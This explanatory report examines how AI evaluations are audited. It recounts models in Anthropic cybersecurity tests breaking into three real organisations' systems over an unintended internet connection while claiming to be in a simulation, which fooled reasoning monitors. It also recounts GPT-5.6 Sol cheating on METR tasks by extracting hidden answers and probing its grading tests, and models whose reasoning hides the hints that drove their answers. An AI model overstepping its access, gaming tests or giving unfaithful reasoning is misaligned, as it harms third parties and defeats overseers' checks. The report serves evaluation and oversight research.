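- the results of a human check;
- how many graded items each conclusion depends on;
- how often the judge changes its own rulings.

Evaluators could fill in most of these from records they already keep, although the last one needs a repeat run. Epstein's own statement has gaps because nobody had recorded the judges' exact versions or the settings that control how random their answers are. Inspect has fields for a scorer's settings, but these don't record why a team gave its judge as much freedom as it did.

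### Evaluations with an open internet connection

In July 2026, run logs revealed a serious mistake that nobody had noticed during the evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find hidden information on a fictional organisation's computers. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

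Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. Anthropic says neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review found it. The July post doesn't explain what each company had assumed. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reported that Irregular also argued in its own post-mortem that fully testing a model's cybersecurity skills requires internet access.

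OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic started searching the transcripts on 23 July and stopped the evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents. It had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to unauthorised access, four of them involving the same organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its post had not detected the activity themselves.

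Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had caught the problem earlier. The company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to keep models off the internet. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but otherwise it generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic doesn't give the sample sizes, but a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs involved.

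The full review in July missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and which Anthropic reported in September. The AI agents used to search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that was going to investigate. An auditor would therefore need a list of all runs, compiled separately from the search, to check that a review has covered them.

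Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cybersecurity work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these, and the search found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

### Interpreting the models' stated reasons

The transcripts included the models' written reasoning. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

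By then Anthropic had tested the explanation. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with changes that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it carried on in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that its actions didn't depend on its stated belief. Anthropic could run this test because it still had the model and could put it back in the same situation, which an auditor can't do with a human evaluator who has given a doubtful reason.

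The episode also shows a weakness of automated readers. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated. A scanner may therefore recognise refusals with 99% accuracy and still miss harmful actions that come with an innocent explanation. People can make similar mistakes. In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its monitoring software as false alarms.

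### A choice nobody knew they were making

People can record only the choices they notice, so if neither company knew that the connection was open, nobody could have entered it in a decision log. A careful log of these evaluations might have covered the wording of the instructions, the choice of test environment and the plan to review a sample of transcripts, and still have described the environment as closed.

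The run logs contained the evidence. The instructions in each transcript stated that there was no internet access, and later entries showed the model using the internet. Nobody compared the two for months, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven. Regular scans could have shortened the delay, and UK AISI's *Analysis* lists misconfigured environments among the problems that scanning transcripts can find.

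A decision log could still have helped if it had required entries for assumptions as well as choices. An entry for the assumption "no internet access" would need to state who tested it, when and how. The two companies might have discovered their misunderstanding when they tried to fill in that entry. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. The log should also include the result of that check, because Inspect can record the name of a test environment's configuration file, but that name doesn't prove that the connection was closed.

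## A scoring rule and a staff survey behind reported results

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR published three estimates of one OpenAI model's ability, all from the same runs. The highest was more than twenty times the lowest because METR had used three different methods to score the runs in which the model cheated. Anyone with the logs could reproduce each estimate. In February, Anthropic had relied largely on a survey of sixteen employees to conclude that one of its own models couldn't do a junior researcher's job, and no one could recalculate that conclusion even with every document from the decision.

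### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

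*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen.

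For an invented model with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 0.55, the formula gives:

| Task length for a person | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

This model would still fail a quarter of one-hour tasks, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean it can be trusted with four hours of work.

The estimate is uncertain when there are few tasks near the horizon. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range where METR had only 14 tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

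The critic could count the 14 tasks because METR publishes details of them. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* refitted METR's data with a curve that didn't have to start at 100% and end at zero. With METR's set of very short tasks left out, the fitted success rate was only about 70% even on the easiest tasks. That figure should be treated with some caution, because the commenter had language models do the work and did little checking beyond seeing that the output looked reasonable. Still, the exercise shows that outsiders can test a choice of curve with little effort once they have the data.

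### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

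METR's report on Sol appears to be its latest to give the horizon with cheating counted both ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer describes 11.3 hours as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

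An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at four-hour tasks, of which it solves 70 honestly, cheats in 20 and fails 10. In 100 attempts at sixteen-hour tasks, it solves 45, cheats in 35 and fails 20. Fitting METR's formula to these numbers gives:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success, 4-hour tasks | Success, 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
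|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 70% | 45% | 12 hours |
| Leave out | 88% | 69% | 43 hours |
| Count as successes | 90% | 80% | 171 hours |

When cheating counts as failure, the success rate crosses 50% between the two task lengths, so the data determine the horizon fairly well. Under the other rules, the success rate is still above 50% at sixteen hours. The horizon then depends on extending the curve past the longest task, where small differences in slope change the estimate a lot. METR warns that 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

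None of the rules is neutral. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly but cheated because that was quicker. Counting it as success gives a model that found the answer key the same credit as one that did the work. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Google DeepMind instead relied on expert judgement for Gemini's two shortcuts.

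METR's standard scoring rule gives the lowest figure, which makes it the least cautious choice for a test of danger. But the rule was already METR's usual practice when it tested Sol, so METR didn't pick it to suit this model. An auditor should be more suspicious of a rule introduced after the scores were known.

### Old logs and new runs

An auditor with the run logs could reproduce all three horizons and then vary choices that METR kept fixed. Some changes need only the stored transcripts:

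| Change | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Score cheating differently | Logs and METR's labels |
| Define cheating more broadly or narrowly | Logs, and time to reread them |
| Drop some tasks or fit another curve | Logs and task lengths |
| Give the model a smaller budget | Logs, for a rough answer |
| Give the model a larger budget | New runs |
| Use another scaffold or reword the instructions | New runs |
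| Add longer tasks | New tasks, timings of people doing them, and new runs |

For a smaller budget, the auditor can cut each transcript off at the lower limit and check whether the model had already finished. This gives only a rough answer, because a model that knows its budget may work differently. For a larger budget, the auditor can check the logs for failed runs that stopped because they hit the limit. If there are none, more budget probably wouldn't have raised the score.

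The choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's results. In one test in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Its best result was 190 times faster than the original with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one, a difference no one could have discovered from the standard scaffold's logs. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about eight hours to reach 200 times and 40 hours to reach 300.

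A different scaffold might also have changed how often Sol cheated. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording influence cheating rates, so rescoring the old runs can't show what Sol would have done under clearer instructions.

Anthropic has also used both methods to correct a single benchmark, BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online. After publishing the Opus 4.6 card, it improved its cheating detector and found more unintended solutions. In the single-agent version, it marked three more answers wrong without rerunning anything, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version, the detector flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

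If three problems are worth 0.24 percentage points, marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the second score to about 85.9%. For eight of those 11 problems, it would have been wrong to assume that a model that cheats would otherwise have failed. That doesn't show how often Sol could have succeeded honestly, because the tasks are very different and Sol's were much longer. But it suggests that closing the loopholes and rerunning a sample of the cheating runs would be a useful check.

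New runs also require a model that is still available. Anthropic later found a bug that had limited some models in its tests to 200,000 tokens of working memory, although they could use a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and reported that its earlier conclusions still held.

Even a perfect recalculation of Sol's horizon would not explain METR's main conclusion. METR didn't believe that Sol met OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It had too little confidence in the horizon to rely on it, and based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

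METR's tests were also becoming too easy to show the limits of the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its expanded task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, relying mainly on one research task and on information from Anthropic, given in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. As tests stop distinguishing between models, evaluators depend more on the judgement of people who work with those models.

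### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, reasoning that a model that did badly on them couldn't do the job. Opus 4.6 did well on most of them. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.612, and Anthropic would have treated the threshold as ruled out only if the score had been below 0.6. A higher score left open whether the model could do the job.

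Anthropic wrote that its decision rested "primarily" on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

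Several of the five who disagreed had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one. For instance, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 of 16.

METR later reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used the same survey, and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The survey supports at least four totals:

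| How to count the five | Respondents who thought the model could do the job within three months |
|---|---|
| Use the first answers | 5 of 16 |
| Use later answers, but keep the first one if there is no later one | 1 of 16 |
| Use later answers and leave out the person without one | 0 of 15 |
| Use later answers and count the missing one as "no" | 0 of 16 |

An auditor with the responses could calculate all four totals, as she could Sol's three horizons. Outsiders could calculate the first and last totals from the published card, but they could not have known about the missing answer.

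### What the answers can support

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises a more serious problem. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have produced the same result, 0 of 16, whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 45% or at 1%. METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely", with a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

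The wording may also have influenced employees' answers. They could read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed the company's next level of safeguards. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this could have encouraged lower estimates, although it rates the wording as a minor issue. The survey also specified "modest" improvements to the scaffold, a word Anthropic left out of its risk report. Someone who thinks modest improvements wouldn't be enough might still expect larger ones to work.

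Anthropic had a sensible reason to contact people whose answers conflicted, but it described contacting only the five whose answers implied more risk. Suppose three of those five had misread the question and really meant no, while two of the other eleven had misread it and really meant yes. The correct total would be four. The original survey would be off by one, at five, but asking only the five again would reduce the total to two. Clarifying only one side's answers can therefore make a result less accurate, even if every conversation is fair.

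METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone to change their answer, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also points out that employees may feel more pressure in a direct exchange than in a survey.

The choice of whom to ask probably affected the answers too. Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time it included people from general research and infrastructure roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less may know less about what it can do. METR also doubted that employees could judge how much a model they had barely used might improve with better tools. Its own experiments on software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

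Employees in this survey estimated the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that range may reflect differences in their jobs, but they probably did not all measure the gain in the same way.

### From the survey to a verdict

Anthropic did not specify in advance how many "yes" answers would have changed its decision. It wrote that for a model at the threshold, it would broadly expect many such answers from most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 might not have been enough, so the disputed count may not have affected the decision.

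Anthropic also considered employees' comments. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job but lacked good enough tools and awareness of context. Others mentioned weak judgement, trouble revising plans, and difficulty keeping track of large codebases. A separate review of how staff used Claude for programming found many tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found easy.

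The result with the experimental scaffold pointed the other way, because it suggested that better tools could bring out abilities the standard tests missed. Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. It also wrote that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already reach the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding. That is consistent with the survey result of 0 of 16 only if those respondents didn't expect such scaffolding within three months.

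Anthropic's evaluation teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate team criticised it, and the company consulted outside experts. The evidence then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, and they made the decision together. Anthropic published much of the evidence but did not explain how much weight the two gave to each part.

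Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded with "Yikes" to the decision to go ahead based on an employee survey. He still agreed with the level of safeguards and thought other companies' systems were worse. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but for different reasons. By the time of its review, METR had its own test results, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's risk report.

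Anthropic defended the survey as a first attempt to measure a model's effect on real research. It thought this could be more accurate than using a fixed set of tasks. Crossing the threshold would have required a certain standard of security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. The verdict mattered less because Opus 4.6 already met the security standard and Anthropic prepared a report on sabotage risks anyway.

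### Later models and a new threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffold. In February, such numbers had fallen after Anthropic talked to the respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with these numbers, but it didn't talk to the respondents this time.

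The share fell slightly, from 5 of 16 (31%) in February, before any follow-up, to 5 of 18 (28%) in the later results. A change this small means little, because the two groups may have contained different people and the questions may not have matched exactly. The published summaries appear to show a rise, from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18, because of a difference in procedure that a reader could easily miss.

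The threshold had changed too. Anthropic was now asking whether a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A survey about entry-level staff is only indirect evidence on either point. If a model can't replace a junior researcher, it presumably can't replace all the senior ones, but it might still speed up their work considerably.

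Anthropic said it had ruled out the new threshold mainly because staff used the model extensively and the model didn't seem close to replacing them. It described this as a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching their work, and conceded that "it is inherently difficult to make its basis legible". To illustrate the judgement, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes that it considered representative and could easily share. In one, a user asked twice for a fact check of a tutorial the model had written and still found errors. An auditor could check the examples against the transcripts, but would need to read a random sample of transcripts to learn how typical they were.

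Analysts' choices also affect whether a threshold defined by a doubling has been met, even though such a threshold looks easier to check. After studying the pace of research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's April threshold counted only acceleration due to AI, so on one simple reading, a pace of 2 times would count as 1.8 times.

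Small differences near the threshold also affect how a company describes its position. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

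In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data by then, but this didn't settle the matter because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains.

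Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days later and again decided that the model didn't trigger the automated-research category. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes that decision, citing METR's estimate of the acceleration. He accepts the decision on biological weapons but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He asks what score would have triggered the biology threshold. METR's tests of individual models don't provide such a score. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it stated that it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

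### Logging a judgement

A log of the February decision could have contained the survey drafts, the invitation list, the original answers, the messages to the five and their replies. It could also have recorded who decided to contact only those five, whether anyone suggested contacting the other eleven, and when the summary became "0 of 16". An auditor would have found the missing answer quickly. Reading the conversations herself would have told her more about possible pressure than the summaries METR received.

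The timing of Anthropic's decision to follow up would be especially informative. If Anthropic had planned, before seeing any results, to check every inconsistent answer, the follow-up would look like routine quality control. If it decided to check only after counting five dissenters, an auditor would want to see whether it had also looked for inconsistencies among the other eleven. An employee who answered "unlikely" but reported a very large productivity gain might have warranted a follow-up too.

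METR's review of the risk report shows how dated drafts can help readers see what changed between versions and why. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished two versions on 27 April. One version assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR published both, listed the two criticisms it had removed from the second, and explained why it removed them.

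An auditor couldn't recompute Anthropic's verdict even from a complete log of the decision, because she would need both the inputs and a rule that turns them into an answer. METR's formula and scoring rule turn a set of runs into a horizon, but Anthropic had no rule for turning 5 of 16, a 427-fold speed-up and a list of complaints about the model's judgement into "below the threshold". Some of the inputs, such as the officer's impressions of daily work, may never have been written down. The decision-makers could record how much weight they gave each piece of evidence, but Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed that people aren't always right about what influenced them.

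The auditor also can't rerun the decision. She could ask the same employees again, but they now know more about the model and about how the company used their answers. She could give the evidence to a new panel that doesn't know the original verdict. If most of its members disagreed with Anthropic, that would be a reason to doubt the decision, but the panel's verdict can't show what the first two decision-makers would have concluded from 5 of 16.

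They could have answered that question in advance by writing down what result would change their minds. Revisions to a written rule are easy to examine, and a company may need to make them, because a fixed rule can be worse than good judgement, particularly when nobody yet knows which evidence matters. In a separate trial for Opus 4.6, experts used the model to help them plan how to reconstruct a virus, and Anthropic counted the critical errors in their plans. Fewer errors meant a more dangerous model. Anthropic first set the warning threshold at 4.5 errors out of 18, then lowered it to 1.8 after further analysis and expert advice. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change didn't affect the verdict. A later model that averaged three would have fallen below the old threshold but not the new one.

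## When AI agents make the analytic choices

AI models make some of the analytic choices an auditor would want to trace. Anthropic used models to search its transcripts for break-ins, and many evaluations use models to grade answers. These examples don't show how often agents pick the tasks, set the number of attempts or decide when to stop improving a scaffold.

AI agents can make analytic choices in statistics. In 2025 tests by Sfeir and colleagues, only one of twelve language models, GPT o3, could correctly estimate the choice models it had proposed. By 2026, researchers were using thousands of agents to carry out analyses from raw data to written report.

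### How far agents disagree

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the football data on red cards and skin tone. Each agent worked inside Inspect and received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which method to use.

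The researchers gave each agent one of five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The other two asked for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these also told the agent not to mention this aim in its report. The share of agents that found the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the strongest request for support than with the instructions that called it probably false. Telling agents that the hypothesis was probably true or false had only a modest effect compared with telling them to search for a supporting analysis. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

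A separate AI auditor read the complete transcript of every run and rejected a third of them. It rejected 57% of runs under the strongest request for support and 23% under neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap between instructions but didn't close it. The auditor needed the transcripts because some agents in pilot runs had confidently reported results they never computed, or had recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models under study, so it may have missed some of the same problems the analysts did.

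Agents can also disagree without any steering. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents six hypotheses to test on ten years of trading data for one investment fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, which is the difference between the two groups' results. For other hypotheses, the most influential choice explained as little as 14% of the variation.

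Agents built on different models chose different methods. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents used one standard measure and every Claude Opus agent used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 counted shares, and the spread in the volume estimates fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. The Codex agents agreed because nearly all of them made the same choice, without having ruled out the alternative. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that a result is robust. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that output varied even between runs with identical settings, and it recommends doing many runs and using models from at least two providers.

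Gao and Xiao then let the Claude agents revise their work. After other AI agents reviewed the work in writing, 42% changed their measure, but the spread of estimates barely changed. After the agents read the five top-rated reports, estimates converged sharply within some groups, mostly through imitation. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without isolation, agents had found and copied each other's files. To tell independent agreement from copying, an auditor would need to know what each agent had read.

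### What complete logs explain

Borjas and Breznau couldn't say which models the human teams in the immigration study had tried and discarded. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes a similar experiment with AI agents in which the researchers could see every step. They ran 160 agents, 40 on each of four questions. They told half the agents to favour immigration and half to oppose it, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, logged its reasons, and chose one of the 100 models to report.

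In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it widened again when the agents chose which model to report. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the disputed gap between human teams. Supporters of immigration more often measured it as a yearly flow, which tended to give positive estimates. Opponents more often used immigrants' share of the population, which tended to give negative estimates.

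Reviewers would have struggled to notice this from the final analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model, not the other 99 the agent had fitted. The experiment can't show that human teams behave the same way, because people don't get their beliefs from a prompt and don't have to fit exactly 100 models.

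The logs also allow a new kind of check. The researchers pooled 4,392 logged analyses of the immigration question that had passed review and asked how unusual a reported result *t* would be among them:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ *t*) and (share with results ≥ *t*)

If only 66 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result as high as the reported one, *m* would be 2 × 66/4,392, or 3%. Were the human teams' results typical of the pool, about 5% of them would have an *m* below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The researchers see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that the agents had explored too narrow a range, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that appeared nowhere in the agents' logs. In Gao and Xiao's study, too, all 150 agents fitted a trend line, although 58% of the human teams in the original study had used a different approach. (Gao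 and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged this.)

Neither agents nor people fully report their analytic choices. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) used language models to extract the decisions from the code of 204 agents and 19 human teams that had analysed the football data. From the written reports alone, they could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. Only 7–9% of decisions had no matching statement in the report, so the reports presumably described many of the unrecovered decisions too vaguely to identify without the code.

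The 7–9% is uncertain because it roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used a different model to match code with text, and they don't know which model was more accurate. Of the most common decisions they found, 60% were missing from a list that Bertran and colleagues had drawn up for the same runs. For example, some agents had tried out models in code they didn't hand in, or had switched off all warnings. An auditor who works only from a checklist of expected decisions would miss choices like these.

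### Predictions and rules fixed in advance

An agent's log can include the agent's predictions. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that study how a simulated four-legged robot finds its way around obstacles. Before each experiment, an agent fills in a card with a prediction and the result that would refute it, and the system locks both once the experiment starts. In one case the robot's score rose by 2.6 points, but the system recorded the hypothesis as false because the card had required a rise of 3. Without the card, someone could easily have reported the 2.6 points as a success.

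Zhang and colleagues ran the system twice, once with a program that advised the agents according to one researcher's stored preferences and once without it. In both versions, the agents refuted about three quarters of the hypotheses they finished testing. The system saved every request for advice, draft proposal and revision. The researchers acknowledge that this audit trail leaves out conversations with collaborators outside the system, the interviews they used to build the preference profile, and differences between the two people who operated the system. Each operator ran only one version, so nobody can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the operator.

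The same gaps could matter in a safety evaluation. Suppose a manager remarks over lunch that a risk score looks too high, and an engineer then asks an agent to double-check the grader. The log would contain the request and everything the agent did, but not the manager's remark. If nobody asks for the same check when a score looks too low, the corrections will tend to favour the company, even if the agent does each check perfectly.

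The Discovery Certification Protocol goes further in fixing rules before anyone sees results. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* to test whether an AI agent's result depended on the experiments it ran. The researchers register the model, budget, baseline, stopping rule and statistical analysis before the run, and score the final output on sealed data only after the agent has committed to it. Every audit that starts uses up part of a preset allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it, so a team can't keep restarting until it passes.

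In one test, an agent had to fill in a table of how well 16 versions of a statistical model predict the performance of yachts. It received two of the values, measured eight and predicted six. Ninety-six fresh agents that couldn't make measurements then tried to match its score, and none succeeded. Their failure is hardly surprising, because half of the table consisted of measurements. If each agent had a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of no successes would be (1 − *p*)⁹⁶. This falls to 1% when *p* is 4.7%, so the protocol uses 4.7% as the upper limit on *p*. A later part of the same audit lacked one of its 60 planned comparisons, so the protocol classed that part as inconclusive.

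Ning and colleagues ran these audits themselves, whereas in formal use an independent body would hold the sealed data and approve the rules. Evaluators could similarly register the number of attempts, how they will treat cheating and when they will exclude a run, whether people or agents make the later choices.

### Does the reasoning text give the reason?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. An auditor could learn from this text why an agent chose a step, provided it includes what influenced the choice. Researchers test whether it does by introducing an influence themselves.

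In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 such switches. The main classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, labeled 69.7% of them as acknowledging the hint, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

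A second classifier, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave different results:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It is in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
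| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint had the second-lowest rate under one method and the highest under the other. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor, works through the chemistry and then picks the professor's answer could pass the keyword search but fail Claude Sonnet 4's check. An auditor who hears that a model is "90% faithful" should therefore ask what counted as an acknowledgement.

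The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These rates can't be applied directly to a current frontier agent designing an evaluation, because the models tested were older or smaller and only had to pick a letter. But the experiments show that a model can act on an influence and write a plausible argument that omits it, as the people choosing stockings did.

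In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports, from the same experiment, that reasoning and answer diverged on the hint in 55.4% of cases. An auditor should therefore ask for the original reasoning, not the explanation in the agent's report. Some companies release only a summary of the reasoning, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that summarising may remove signs of doubt and changes of mind.

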